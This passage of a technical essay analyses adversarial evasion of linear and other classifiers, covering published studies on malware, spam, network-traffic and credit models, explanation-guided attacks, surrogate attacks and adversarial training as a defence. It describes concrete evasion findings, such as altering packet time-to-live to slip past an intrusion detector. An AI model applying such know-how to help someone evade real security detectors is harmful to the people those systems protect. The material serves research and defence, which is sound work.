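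Standard attacks on images also do not follow the correlations in the data. *Adversarially Robust Training through Structured Gradient Regularization* (2018) reports that correlations between the changes these attacks make to different pixels fade with distance much faster than correlations between the image's own pixels.

### A limited change can still end in an implausible record

A Mahalanobis budget limits the change δ but does not directly limit the altered input x + δ, so an input that was unusual before the attack can still be unusual afterwards. In the sign-reversal example, the input (−0.4, −1.4) also has a logit of 1.6, but only 0.8 per cent of positive inputs lie at least as far from the positive mean. The covariance-constrained attack moves it to (−1.5, −2.25), which is just as far from the negative mean.

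Erdemir and colleagues present a theorem linking a smaller Mahalanobis length to more realistic adversarial examples. But the proof evaluates the probability density of the perturbation δ under a normal distribution centred on zero, so it concerns the size of the change. Their main measurement has the same limitation. On a Twitter spam dataset, the average squared distance of 1,660 perturbations was 1.28 with the covariance budget and 2.1 with the ordinary L2 budget. The covariance budget restricts this quantity, so the lower figure is unsurprising. A two-dimensional plot gives some evidence about where the altered accounts end up. Those altered under the covariance budget overlapped better with legitimate accounts, but the comparison is only visual.

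A covariance matrix also doesn't encode hard rules, so the formula may, for instance, give an applicant 1.4 missed payments. Djilani and colleagues enforce such rules directly, with an attack that penalises each broken rule and repairs the record after every gradient step. On credit records with 28 features and nine rules, the attack reduced the accuracy of two pre-trained models for tabular data to 8.5 and 10.2 per cent on the class under attack. The attacker could thus often succeed under hard rules alone, though a record can satisfy all nine and still be a rare combination of values.

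### On-manifold attacks on tabular data

*Crafting Imperceptible On-Manifold Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data* (He, Stevens and colleagues, 2025) uses a variational autoencoder (VAE) to learn the usual relationships between features. A VAE is a neural network with an encoder that compresses each record, here into 8 or 16 numbers, and a decoder that turns those numbers back into a record. Training rewards accurate reconstruction of real records, so decoded records tend to combine values in the ways real records do. The attacker adjusts the compressed numbers until the decoded record fools the classifier, with a penalty on large adjustments. Researchers call this an on-manifold attack, where the manifold is the region of feature space that contains realistic records.

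The team compared the attack with FGSM and PGD on six datasets and three kinds of nonlinear classifier. An altered record counted as an outlier if its compressed version was too far from the average of the training data, measured by Mahalanobis distance. The table gives the results for one classifier, an ordinary feed-forward neural network.

| Dataset | Records | FGSM: success | FGSM: outliers | VAE attack: success | VAE attack: outliers |
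|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing | 11,430 | 94.6% | 100% | 98.0% | 17.8% |
| Forest cover | 581,012 | 92.4% | 100% | 88.7% | 36.1% |
| Census income | 30,162 | 95.8% | 78.2% | 51.0% | 16.5% |
| Electricity prices | 45,312 | 59.6% | 0% | 80.2% | 3.0% |
| Handwritten digits | 10,992 | 77.0% | 0% | 90.8% | 5.5% |
| German credit | 1,000 | 98.7% | 78.0% | 9.4% | 0% |

Staying close to the usual patterns did not lower the attacker's success rate on the phishing data, but roughly halved it on the census data. The attack failed on the German credit data, where the VAE had too few records to learn from and reproduced only 74 per cent of the categorical values correctly. He et al. also multiply each success rate by the share of altered records that are not outliers. By this measure, plain PGD scored 70.4 per cent on the German data and the VAE attack scored 9.4 per cent.

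The outlier rates should be read with caution because they come from the same VAE that the attacker uses, so the test measures distance in the space where the attack penalises large changes. The paper's formula also compares the distance with a threshold meant for the squared distance. When the VAE compresses each input to 16 numbers, the cut-off would be 26.3 instead of 5.1. If the software follows the formula, all the outlier rates are too low, which might explain the zeros for FGSM.

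The VAE attack also changed several features at once, an average of 4.66 out of 12 on the census data. The team tried to reduce this number by penalising the total change to the record, but the strongest penalty lowered it only to 4.55 and cut the success rate from 51 to 29 per cent. An attacker who has to preserve the relationships between features may be unable to change only a few of them.

### Actions that move several features

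Some people can alter their records only by doing something in the world, and one action may then change several features. Let a be the vector of actions, and let B be a matrix whose columns give the effect of one unit of each action on every feature. The change in the features is δ = Ba, and the change in the logit is

w·Ba = (Bᵀw)·a.

The relevant weights are therefore the entries of Bᵀw, one for each action. If the budget limits the actions instead of the feature changes, all the earlier forecasts apply with Bᵀw in place of w.

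Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, give a credit example. A lender approves a loan when

salary + 5 × bank balance − 225,000

reaches zero, with all amounts in dollars. An applicant with a salary of 75,000 and a balance of 25,000 falls short by 25,000. Someone who simply typed in new figures could raise the salary by 25,000 or the balance by 5,000. But the applicant saves 30 per cent of any salary, so a real pay rise of 10,000 also adds 3,000 to the balance and is enough for approval. This applicant is not cheating, but the arithmetic is the same as for an attacker.

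In matrix form, w is (1, 5) and Bᵀw is (2.5, 5), because each extra dollar of salary adds 1 to the score directly and 1.5 through savings. This can change which feature the applicant acts on. Suppose that adding a dollar to the balance by other means takes three times as much effort as adding a dollar to the salary. Going by the coefficients alone, the applicant would raise the balance, which adds 1.67 points per unit of effort against 1 for salary. But salary adds 2.5 points per unit of effort when its effect on savings is included, so it is the better choice.

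An action can also leave a model's output unchanged even though it changes features with large weights. *Causal Strategic Linear Regression* (Shavit, Edelman and Axelrod, 2020) gives the example of a driver who buys a new car, which raises the car's safety rating by 2 and the insurer's potential loss by $10,000. If the insurer's formula took $100 off the premium for each safety point and added 2 cents for each dollar of potential loss, the two $200 changes would cancel out.

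When the features influence one another, a forecaster can calculate B from the direct effects. Fang, Chen and Ansell (2026), in *Effort-Centric Fairness in Lending Decisions*, put the direct effect of each feature on every other in a matrix A and use

B = (I − A)⁻¹,

where I is the identity matrix. This adds up the effects along every causal path. Suppose that in the running example, with weights (2, −1, 0.5), raising feature 1 by one unit directly raises feature 2 by 0.5 and feature 3 by 0.2, while raising feature 2 by one unit raises feature 3 by 0.4. An action that raises feature 1 by one unit then raises feature 3 by 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.4 in total. The weight of this action is 2 − 0.5 + 0.2 = 1.7.

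Fang and colleagues count only direct changes as effort, since the changes these cause in other features take no further work. They applied the method to logistic regressions trained on mortgage data. Rejected women needed more effort than rejected men to win approval, even when the models met standard fairness criteria.

People may be uncertain about both the classifier and the causal links. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) uses the same rule for a linear classifier, but its applicants look for the least demanding effort that they believe will succeed with at least a chosen probability. A forecast of their actions then depends on their beliefs about B and w.

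Correlations alone do not determine B. In Karimi and colleagues' example, salary and bank balance are correlated, but a gift of money would raise the applicant's balance without affecting their salary. Predicting actions therefore requires causal knowledge that Σ does not contain.

In one case, though, the best actions produce the covariance-constrained attack. If an attacker minimises the squared length of a, then a is proportional to Bᵀw and the features move in proportion to BBᵀw. Shavit and colleagues derive the same expression for people who weigh a better score against the square of their effort. Suppose also that the features vary in the population because the quantities the attacker can act on vary independently, each with variance 1. Then BBᵀ equals Σ, and the attacker moves the features in proportion to Σw.

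The suppressor example fits this description if the attacker can act on the signal s and the noise d. Raising s by one unit raises only x_1 by one, while raising d by one unit raises both features by one. With weights (1, −1), the change in s raises the logit by 1 and the change in d has no effect on it, so the attacker lowers only the signal. At a logit of 1, the perturbation is (−1, 0), as before.

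### Copied features

Exact copies show most plainly how much the effect of correlation depends on what the attacker can edit. If x_2 is a copy of x_1 and their weights add up to 2, the split between the weights doesn't affect predictions on normal data, but it does affect the distance to the boundary for an attacker who can edit the copies separately. The table gives this distance at a logit of 1.

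| Weights | L1 distance | L2 distance | L∞ distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 0.71 | 0.5 |
| (3, −1) | 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.25 |

Splitting the weight equally doubles the L1 distance, because the largest weight falls from 2 to 1, and raises the L2 distance by 41 per cent. The L∞ distance stays the same because the absolute weights still add up to 2. Weights with opposite signs make the model easier to attack under all three norms.

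With weights of (2, 0), the L2 attacker lowers only x_1, so the copies no longer match and comparing them would expose the edit. An attacker who has to keep them equal must lower both by 0.5, however the weights are split, because w_1 + w_2 = 2. The same is true of an attacker who changes the underlying quantity that both columns record.

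## How closely do explanations match attacks in experiments?

Experiments that compare attacks with explanations mostly use LIME or SHAP, which assign weights to features by querying the model. Some researchers apply them even to logistic regression, where they could read the coefficients directly. When such an explanation does not match an attack, the cause may be the attack, the explanation method or the way the study scores agreement. The coefficients could still have predicted what a well-informed attacker would do.

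### How LIME and SHAP produce weights

LIME explains one prediction at a time. It makes many altered copies of the input, records the model's output f for each copy, and fits a linear function g to those outputs. Copies that resemble the original count for more. As Amich and Eshete (2021), in *Explanation-Guided Diagnosis of Machine Learning Evasion Attacks*, set it out, LIME chooses g to minimise

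Σ π(x′_i)(f(x′_i) − g(x′_i))²,

where x′_i is the i-th copy and π(x′_i) is its importance in the fit. The coefficients of g are the explanation.

If f is the logit of a logistic regression, LIME recovers w exactly given enough copies, because the logit is linear. If f is the probability, the coefficients are close to p(1 − p)w when the copies are near the input, but this approximation is less accurate for copies further away because the probability is not linear. If f is only the predicted label, LIME gets much less information. Far from the decision boundary, nearly every copy gets the same label, so all the coefficients are close to zero. The random choice of copies also adds noise, which can easily give a feature with a small weight the wrong sign.

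SHAP can use the same kind of regression, but it weights the copies so that the coefficients approximate Shapley values. For the logit of a linear model with independent features, the Shapley value is again w_j(x_j − μ_j). A feature at its mean therefore gets a value of zero, whatever its weight, even though an attacker could still change it.

With yes-or-no features, an explanation can differ greatly depending on whether it is computed before or after the attack. Suppose a malware detector gives a weight of −0.9 to a feature found in 1 per cent of files. In a file without the feature, its SHAP value is −0.9 × (0 − 0.01) = 0.009. Once an attacker adds the feature, the value becomes −0.9 × (1 − 0.01) = −0.891. An explanation of the original file would rank this feature near the bottom, even if it were the best one to add, while an explanation of the altered file could rank it at the top.

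### Malware edits compared with later explanations

Amich and Eshete used explanations of the altered inputs. Five of their eight models, including a logistic regression, classified Windows programs from a set of 40,000, half of them malware. The 1,549 yes-or-no features recorded what each program did in a test environment, such as which libraries it loaded. The attacker knew the features but not the model, and could add features to a malware sample but not remove them. It kept adding features until the model labelled the sample benign. The team then ran LIME on the altered sample and checked the sign of the weight on each added feature.

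They called a sample "highly correlated" if it evaded the model and more than half of its changed features pushed towards the wrong class. This measure counts signs and does not use a correlation coefficient. They also recorded the share of changes that worked against the attacker by pushing towards the true class. Across the eight models, an average of 55 per cent of samples were highly correlated, and 36 per cent of the changes worked against the attacker.

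In a second attack, the attacker changed only features that, according to an explanation of the original input, supported the true class. The table shows both attacks for five of the models. Only the first row is for a linear model.

| Model and data | Highly correlated samples: original attack | Wrong-way changes: original attack | Highly correlated samples: guided attack | Wrong-way changes: guided attack |
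|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, program behaviour | 35.0% | 38.9% | 96.3% | 6.0% |
| Neural network, program behaviour | 34.6% | 33.0% | 92.0% | 14.2% |
| Random forest, program behaviour | 36.1% | 60.7% | 48.5% | 51.3% |
| Neural network, program files | 96.7% | 4.9% | 97.8% | 2.7% |
| Neural network, handwritten digits | 44.3% | 49.4% | 64.5% | 43.4% |

The averages combine datasets with very different results. For features extracted from program files without running them, almost all changes helped the attacker, even when made without guidance.

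### Why the logistic regression shows a gap

An attacker who followed the gradient of the logistic regression would add only features with negative weights, so no change would work against them. The original attacker did not have the gradient. When an attacker adds features blindly, the share of changes that work against them will be about the same as the share of absent features with positive weights. The 39 per cent may therefore reflect the mix of signs in the model, and it does not measure how well coefficients predict an informed attack.

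The guided attack, which chose features by their explanations, supports this reading. With the same model and the same rule against removing features, it cut the wrong-way share to 6 per cent. The model's accuracy was 95 per cent on unaltered samples, 22 per cent under the original attack and zero under the guided attack.

Errors in the explanations probably account for most of the remaining 6 per cent. The sign of a coefficient is the same for every input, so exact explanations before and after the attack would show the same additions as helpful. Amich and Eshete also attribute the remaining errors to the limited accuracy and stability of LIME and SHAP. When they ran SHAP 100 times on the same image of a digit, its values varied by about 1 per cent on average.

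Limits on feature values can cause a different kind of mismatch, in which the features with the largest weights stay unchanged, as in the attacks on Drebin. But limits alone would not make an informed attacker add a feature that raises the score. They also did not prevent evasion here, since the guided attack succeeded on every sample.

The scoring makes the gap look larger than it is, because every changed feature counts equally. Suppose an attacker adds five features with weights of −2, −0.5, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.2. Three of the five changes raise the logit, so the sample does not count as highly correlated, yet the logit falls by 2.1 overall and the coefficients explain the whole fall. The samples that are not highly correlated also include all failed attacks, regardless of which features were changed. For the logistic regression, failures could make up about a third of the 65 per cent.

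A follow-up paper, *EG-Booster* (Amich and Eshete, 2021), added this kind of guidance to seven standard attacks on image classifiers. The method drops changes to pixels that already count against the true class and adds changes to pixels that support it. The evasion rate rose by an average of 28.8 per cent on a network trained on MNIST digits, and by 6.2 and 5.4 per cent on two networks trained on CIFAR-10 photographs. None of the models was linear. On a logistic regression, FGSM already moves every feature with a nonzero weight in the direction that helps evasion, so the method would have nothing to correct.

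### SHAP-guided changes to network traffic

Mangiacapre, Nascita and colleagues (2026), in *When Explanations Help Attackers*, asked whether explanations would help an attacker evade a detector of malicious network traffic. The detector was a convolutional neural network with about 540,000 parameters, so this is not a test of a linear model either. It classified each connection using six measurements from each of its first ten packets, 60 inputs in all.

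The team ranked the inputs by their median SHAP values over 100 malicious connections. The highest-ranked was the time-to-live of the fourth packet, which limits how many more routers the packet may pass through. They then took 100 other malicious connections and changed the three top-ranked inputs one at a time, moving each in whole steps towards its limits until the label changed to benign. Changing the fourth packet's time-to-live was enough for 94 of the 100 connections, and the other two inputs did not help with the remaining six. The 94 per cent evasion rate therefore includes changes of any permitted size.

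The baseline attacker, who picked up to three inputs at random and tried each separately, succeeded on 54 per cent of connections. This is close to the roughly 57 per cent expected from the inputs' individual success rates in the random trials, where 18 of the 60 inputs changed the label at least sometimes. SHAP clearly beat random guessing, but Mangiacapre and colleagues did not compare it with the network's gradient, which is the more relevant baseline for an attacker who has access to the model.

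The SHAP ranking also failed to predict which of the other inputs an attacker could use. Packet direction accounted for 11 to 27 per cent of total importance, depending on the type of attack, but changing it never altered the label. The TCP flags, which are control codes in the packet header, had little importance, yet changing them in several of the packets worked every time the random attacker tried it. An input can contribute a lot to a prediction and still leave the attacker little room to change it. Direction has only two possible values, whereas the time-to-live can go up to 255. To change the label, the attacker had to raise the time-to-live well above 128, the value in most benign connections.

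### Attackers who cannot see the coefficients

An attacker who works from a surrogate has to overshoot its boundary to allow for the uncertainty in the coefficients. In the case that Gubri studied, the attacker knows the training method but not the training data. For a logistic regression without regularisation and a large training set of n inputs, the fitted coefficients vary from one sample to another with a covariance matrix of approximately

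(XᵀWX)⁻¹,

where X is the table of training inputs and W is a diagonal matrix with p(1 − p) for each input. The attacker uses this matrix to estimate how uncertain the target's logit is for an altered input, and that uncertainty determines how much longer the perturbation must be.

For one spam message and a 95 per cent chance of success, the L2 perturbation had to be 1.28 times as long with a regularised surrogate, 1.33 times as long with an unregularised one, and 12.06 times as long with a second unregularised routine. After that last attack, the surrogate assigned the message a probability of less than one in 10⁷⁵ of being spam, but the attack still had a one in twenty chance of failing against the target.

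The large factor comes mainly from the unstable 41st coefficient, whose estimate of −48.08 had a standard error of at least 36. The L2 attack therefore relied heavily on a feature whose weight in the target could plausibly have been −120 or even positive. Lengthening the perturbation increases both the expected fall in the target's logit and the uncertainty about that fall, so the chance of success levels off below 100 per cent. Gubri calculated these success rates from the formula and did not train a second model to count how many attacks worked.

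Strong regularisation reduced the required factor because it makes the coefficients vary less between training sets. Gubri suggests that a defender may therefore have to trade off accuracy and security when choosing the penalty.

Correlation between features makes the coefficients more uncertain by inflating the variances in (XᵀWX)⁻¹. Suppose two equally informative features have a correlation of 0.95, and the attacker and the defender each train a model on their own sample of 50 inputs per class. The attacker's surrogate might have weights of (1.2, −0.1) and the defender's target (0.2, 0.9), all within about one standard error of the true values. The two models have nearly the same accuracy, about 71 per cent, and both give the input (0.91, 0.91) a logit of 1. The attacker computes the smallest perturbation that brings the surrogate's logit to zero and applies it to the target, and the table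 shows the result.

| Attack on the surrogate | Perturbation | Change in the target's logit | Factor needed to reach the target's boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2 | (−0.83, 0.07) | −0.10 | 9.7 |
| L∞ | (−0.77, 0.77) | +0.54 | none works |
| Covariance-constrained | (−0.90, −0.85) | −0.95 | 1.06 |

The L2 attack barely affects the target because it mostly changes feature 1, which has little weight in that model. The L∞ attack makes things worse for the attacker by raising feature 2. The covariance-constrained attack lowers both features, which has nearly the same combined effect in both models. An attacker with a surrogate may therefore do better to preserve the correlations between features, even if nobody checks the altered record for unusual combinations.

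With uncorrelated features and the same amount of data, the problem almost disappears. Typical weights would be (1.3, 0.9) for the surrogate and (1.0, 1.2) for the target, and the L2 attack would need a factor of only 1.05.

### People who are told the weights

In *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020) tested how people respond to a linear scoring rule. They recruited 1,557 smartphone users in Kenya and gave them an app modelled on those lenders use to set credit limits from phone use. The app recorded behaviour such as the number of calls and texts, and offered a new challenge each week. In one challenge, participants could earn up to 1,000 Kenyan shillings if the app guessed that they were high earners.

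The guess came from a linear model with three features. Some participants saw only the goal and the reward. Others also saw the coefficients, expressed as the payment for each extra call or text, and could use a calculator to see what different behaviour would earn. Nobody who had seen the coefficients for a goal later received the version that hid them.

The payment rose steadily with the score, so participants had no decision boundary to cross. The team assumed that the effort of changing a behaviour grows with the square of the change, with a separate effort weight for each behaviour, as in the weighted squared budget. Each behaviour should then change by its coefficient divided by its effort weight.

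The team had estimated the costs by offering to pay participants for single behaviours in other weeks. Offering one US cent per text led participants to send about 24.5 more texts a week, while offering one cent for each person called during working hours led them to call only 0.5 more people. Both effects were clearly distinguishable from zero.

The table compares the rule's coefficients with the changes the formula predicts for a typical participant and with the average changes the team observed. Standard errors are in brackets.

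| Weekly behaviour | Coefficient (cents per action) | Estimated cost | Predicted change | Observed change, coefficients hidden | Observed change, coefficients shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outgoing calls | 0.625 | 0.591 | +1.1 | −6.6 (9.9) | +11.8 (9.1) |
| Outgoing texts | −0.395 | 0.035 | −11.3 | +14.4 (16.4) | −15.7 (15.0) |
| Incoming texts | 0.065 | 0.038 | +1.7 | +12.0 (20.6) | −11.9 (18.8) |

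Outgoing calls have the largest coefficient, but texts are so much easier to change that the formula predicts a response about ten times as large for outgoing texts. On average, participants who saw the coefficients did change their texts more than their calls, and they moved both in the rewarded direction. Those who did not see the coefficients moved both in the wrong direction.

*Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification* (2021), a theoretical paper on how people respond to classifiers, similarly describes the responses as mostly in the right direction but highly variable when participants saw the coefficients, and often in the wrong direction when they did not. This summary should be more cautious, because none of the six observed changes is statistically distinguishable from zero, and the two groups differ by only about 1.4 standard errors for outgoing calls and texts.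 The results are compatible with the formula, but also with no response.

Participants received fewer texts when they saw the coefficients, although the rule slightly rewarded incoming texts. A likely reason is that people who send fewer texts get fewer replies. In both groups, incoming and outgoing texts moved together. The team's cost estimates left out such links between behaviours because the data were too noisy to measure them.

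The errors of the standard rules are further, indirect evidence that people responded. Across challenges based on income, intelligence and phone activity, the typical error was 23 per cent larger when participants saw the coefficients than when they did not.

A forecaster who can't run such an experiment may still be able to estimate the costs. Björkegren and colleagues asked 177 people, including researchers, staff of the Kenyan research centre and online workers in the US, to predict how participants would respond to payments for single behaviours. The costs implied by their answers were too low on the whole, but correlated at 0.75 with the experimental estimates. Since the forecast depends on the ratio of each behaviour's coefficient to its cost, estimates that were all too low by the same factor would still rank the behaviours correctly.

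## What happens to the coefficients when a defender trains against the attack?

A defender who expects an attack can allow for it during training, which changes the coefficients the model learns. With a linear model, the defender does not have to simulate attacks, because the damage done by the best attack is a simple function of the coefficients.

### The worst-case loss

Let the margin m be the logit counted in favour of the true class, so that m is z for a positive input and −z for a negative one. The model is right when m is above zero, and the log loss is ln(1 + e^(−m)). The loss rises as the margin falls, so an attacker who wants the highest loss looks for the lowest margin. A perturbation of size ε can lower the margin by at most ε‖w‖_*, where ‖w‖_* is the dual norm of the weights. The worst-case loss is therefore

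ln(1 + e^(−(m − ε‖w‖_*))).

In the running example, an L∞ budget of 0.3 lowers the margin by 0.3 × 3.5 = 1.05, from 1.75 to 0.70, and raises the loss from 0.16 to 0.40. The same budget leaves a margin of 1.06 under L2 and 1.15 under L1.

In adversarial training, the defender chooses the weights that minimise the average worst-case loss instead of the average ordinary loss. The worst-case loss penalises the dual norm of the weights, which is the L1 norm (the sum of the absolute weights) against an L∞ attacker and the largest absolute weight against an L1 attacker.

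Shrinking all the weights and the intercept by the same factor doesn't make a linear model harder to attack. Halving them, for example, halves the dual norm of the weights but also halves every margin, so the attacker needs the same perturbation as before. The model becomes harder to attack only if its decision boundary moves, which requires changing the proportions of the weights or the intercept relative to them.

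### Sparse weights against one attacker, even weights against another

Suppose two equally common classes are normally distributed with the same covariance matrix Σ. An L∞ attacker who faces a positive weight lowers that feature by ε in the positive class and raises it by ε in the negative class, so the difference between the class means shrinks by 2ε. If the weight is negative, the difference changes by 2ε in the other direction. Each class is still normal with covariance Σ, so the best weights after the attack are

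w = Σ⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₋ − 2εs),

where s contains the signs of the weights. If neither sign is consistent with the formula for some feature, that feature's weight is zero. For an L1 attacker, who changes only the feature with the largest absolute weight, s has a single non-zero entry unless several weights tie for the largest.

Take three uncorrelated features with variance 1 in each class and mean differences of 2, −1 and 0.5. Ordinary training gives the weights of the running example. With a budget of 0.3, adversarial training gives these:

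| Attacker the defender trains against | Weights |
|---|---|
| None | (2, −1, 0.5) |
| L1 | (1.4, −1, 0.5) |
| L2 | (1.48, −0.74, 0.37) |
| L∞ | (1.4, −0.4, 0) |

Training against the L∞ attacker reduces the absolute value of each weight by 0.6, except for feature 3, whose weight drops to zero because its class means differ by less than 0.6. The attacker could reverse that difference, so using the feature would make the model less accurate under attack. Training against the L1 attacker reduces only the largest weight by 0.6, which brings the weights closer together. Training against the L2 attacker multiplies all three weights by 0.74. Since the intercept is zero, the model makes the same decisions as before and is just as easy to attack.

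Chalasani, Chen and colleagues (2018) prove a related result for the L∞ case in *Concise Explanations of Neural Networks using Adversarial Training*. They consider one step of gradient descent and assume that the features are independent within each class. Let a_j be half the difference between the class means of feature j. A small non-zero weight then grows or shrinks, on average, at a rate proportional to

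a_j sign(w_j) − ε.

If the weight has the same sign as the class difference, it shrinks whenever ε exceeds |a_j|, the same threshold as in the table. If it has the opposite sign, it shrinks at a rate proportional to ε + |a_j|. The theorem holds for several loss functions and does not require normal distributions, but it describes a single step, not the weights at the end of training.

### When the features are correlated

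Assuming that features are independent excludes the cases in which coefficients are hardest to interpret, but the formula with Σ still covers them. In the sign-reversal example, the features have a correlation of 0.95 and mean differences of 1.1 and 0.85, and ordinary training gives weights of 3 and −2. The next table shows how training with a budget of 0.125 changes the weights and accuracy. The attacks in the last two columns use the same budget.

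| Attacker the defender trains against | Weights | Accuracy, no attack | Accuracy, L1 attack | Accuracy, L∞ attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (3, −2) | 74% | 63% | 56% |
| L1 | (0.44, 0.44) | 69% | 67% | 64% |
| L2 | (0.76, 0.10) | 70% | 67% | 66% |
| L∞ | (0.85, 0) | 71% | 66% | 66% |

All three kinds of adversarial training remove the negative weight on feature 2, because large weights of opposite sign let an attacker change the model's output a lot but add little accuracy. The L∞ defender drops the feature, while the L1 defender gives it as much weight as feature 1. Two analysts with the same data and budget could publish coefficients that lead to opposite conclusions about whether feature 2 matters. In this example, the L2 defence is a form of ridge regression, with about 0.33 added to each diagonal entry of Σ.

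The two defences differ more in the suppressor example, where x_2 carries no information about the class but its weight of −1 cancels noise in x_1. Against an L∞ attacker with a budget of 0.1, the weights become (0.6, −0.4), and the suppressor's weight is zero at budgets of one sixth or more. The defender gives up the noise cancelling because the attacker can exploit it. Against an L1 attacker, the two weights shrink but stay equal in size, for example (0.8, −0.8) at a budget of 0.1. An L1 attacker can use each unit of budget on only one of the two features, so the second weight adds nothing to the damage. Adversarial training therefore doesn't always remove suppressors, and a reader who wants coefficients that reflect the class differences would have to know which attacker the defender trained against.

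### The difference from weight decay

Weight decay, another name for regularisation, adds a penalty such as λ‖w‖₁ to the average loss. The worst-case loss contains the same norm, but inside the logarithm. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that, as a result, the penalty in adversarial training can fade once the model classifies its inputs confidently, while weight decay continues at full strength.

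An input's worst-case loss rises with the dual norm at a rate of ε times the probability that the model, under attack, assigns to the wrong class. For the running example with an L∞ budget of 0.3, that probability is 0.33 and the rate is 0.10. For an input with a margin of 10, the rate is about 0.00004. Confidently classified inputs therefore add almost no penalty on the weights, so inputs near the boundary largely determine which weights remain. If the model can't fit the data well, the penalty does not fade, and Goodfellow and colleagues warn that adversarial training then makes the underfitting worse.

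Adversarial training with ε = 0.25 gave good results on a neural network for MNIST digits, but even an L1 coefficient of 0.0025 on the first layer was too strong, and the network got stuck with an error above 5 per cent on its training data. However, ε and the L1 coefficient are not on the same scale. In a logistic regression whose average probability of error under attack was 2 per cent, an ε of 0.25 would push the weights toward zero about as strongly as an L1 coefficient of 0.005.

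For support vector machines (SVMs), there is an exact equivalence between a kind of adversarial training and ordinary regularisation. Xu, Caramanis and Mannor proved it in 2009, and Demontis, Russu and colleagues (2017) explain its consequences for security in *On Security and Sparsity of Linear Classifiers for Adversarial Settings*. An SVM uses the hinge loss, which is zero for a margin of 1 or more and 1 − m below that. The attacker in the theorem has one total budget c for the whole training set and can divide it among the inputs at will. If the classes overlap, so that no boundary separates them, training against this attacker is the same as minimising

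c‖w‖_* + the sum of the ordinary hinge losses.

The penalty moves outside the loss because all the inputs share one budget. When the classes overlap, at least one input always has a positive loss, where the hinge loss is linear. The attacker can use the whole budget on that input and raise the total loss by exactly c‖w‖_*, the largest increase possible. When each input has its own budget, as in the worst-case logistic loss, the attacker cannot concentrate the budget on one input, so the penalty stays inside the loss.

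The theorem pairs each attacker with a regulariser. A standard SVM, which penalises the L2 norm of the weights, suits an L2 attacker. An SVM that penalises the largest weight suits an L1 attacker, and one that penalises the L1 norm suits an L∞ attacker.

Chalasani and colleagues compared L∞ adversarial training with an L1 penalty in logistic regressions trained on a mushroom dataset and an email dataset (Spambase). They explained the models' predictions with integrated gradients, which on a linear model gives each feature a share proportional to its weight times its distance from a baseline value. They measured how concentrated these explanations were with the Gini index, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when a few features account for most of the total.

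| Dataset | Training | Rise in Gini index | Loss of accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | Adversarial, ε = 0.1 | 0.07 | 1.5% |
| Mushroom | L1 penalty, λ = 0.01 | 0.06 | 2.5% |
| Spambase | Adversarial, ε = 0.1 | 0.12 | 0.9% |
| Spambase | L1 penalty, λ = 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.3% |

Adversarial training and an L1 penalty give similar results. Adversarial training produces slightly more concentrated explanations on both datasets, but it lowers accuracy more on Spambase. The team adds that adversarial training also makes the models robust. That is plausible, but these figures cover only explanations and accuracy on unaltered data, so they don't show how much more robust the adversarially trained models were than the ones with an L1 penalty.

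### Measuring evenness

Security researchers recommended even weights before they had this theory. *Adversarial Feature Selection against Evasion Attacks* (Zhang, Chan and colleagues, 2016) explains that a robust classifier should not change its decision when only a few features change, and that evenly spread weights force the attacker to change more features.

Demontis and colleagues measure evenness by

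E = ‖w‖₁ / (d‖w‖_∞),

where d is the number of features. E is 1 when all the absolute weights are equal and 1/d when only one weight is non-zero. In the running example it is 3.5/(3 × 2) = 0.58. With the adversarially trained weights for uncorrelated features, it rises to 0.69 after training against the L1 attacker, falls to 0.43 after training against the L∞ attacker, and stays at 0.58 for L2.

To reach the boundary, an L1 attack must move an input a distance of |z|/‖w‖_∞, which equals E × d × |z|/‖w‖₁, where E is the evenness. If two models have the same number of features, L1 norm and logit for an input, the input is twice as far from the boundary in the model with twice the evenness. But evenness alone doesn't make a model secure, because a model with perfectly even weights and small logits is still easy to evade.

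An older measure, which Zhang and colleagues also describe, sorts the weights by absolute size and adds up the share of the total held by the top one, the top two, and so on:

E′ = (2/(d − 1)) × (d − the sum of these d shares).

E′ runs from 0 to 1. In the running example, the shares are 0.57, 0.86 and 1, and E′ is 0.57, almost the same as E. But the two can differ widely. If a model has one weight of 10 and 99 weights of 1, E is 0.11 and E′ is 0.92. The better guide depends on the features. If the attacker can change a feature by any amount, an L1 attack depends only on the large weight, and E is right. If the features are yes-or-no, the attacker can change the feature with the large weight only once and is then left with the 99 small weights, so E′ is closer to the truth.

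Designers often discard weak features to save computing time, but several earlier studies found that this can make evasion easier. A spam filter with a smaller dictionary may be just as accurate on ordinary email but let a spammer through after fewer edits. Against an L∞ attacker, by contrast, dropping weak features is the best defence. Zhang and colleagues choose the features that maximise accuracy plus a multiple of the "hardness of evasion". They define this as the smallest number of changes that gets a malicious input past the classifier, averaged over malicious inputs.

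### Spam filters and PDF malware

Demontis and colleagues trained linear SVMs with five regularisers on two security tasks. One was spam filtering with 200 yes-or-no word features, where the attacker could add or remove words. The other was detecting malicious PDF files from counts of 114 keywords. Removing a keyword can break a malicious file, so in this task the attacker could only raise the counts, up to the highest value in the training data.

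The SVM that penalised the largest weight lost performance most slowly as the attacker changed more features, as the theory predicts for attacks that change few features. The team proposed a mixture of the L∞ and L1 penalties, which was nearly as secure and set many more weights to zero, so the classifier needed less memory and time. Each SVM had only 500 training samples. The team chose all the settings partly for how even they made the weights, so all five penalties compared were tuned with security in mind. In a small demonstration on an image of a handwritten 9, the standard SVM withstood an L2 attack better than the SVM that was strongest against L1. Demontis and colleagues did not test an L∞ attack, so the case for sparse weights here is only theoretical.

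On the PDF data, evenness ranked the security of two models in the wrong order. The SVM with the mixed penalty had less even weights than the standard SVM but was more secure. Demontis and colleagues explain that the evenness measure, E, counts every weight, while this attacker could only raise features, which helps the attacker only when a feature's weight is negative.

The small addition-only detector from the discussion of Drebin shows how this can happen. Its weights are 2, 1 and 0.5 for the three features in the app and −0.4 and −0.9 for the two absent ones. If the defender changes the first two weights to 1.2 and 1.8, evenness rises from 0.48 to 0.53 and the app's score stays at 1.1. The attack stays the same, because the attacker can only add the two absent features, and their weights haven't changed. A useful measure for this attacker would cover only the negative weights of features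 that the attacker can add.

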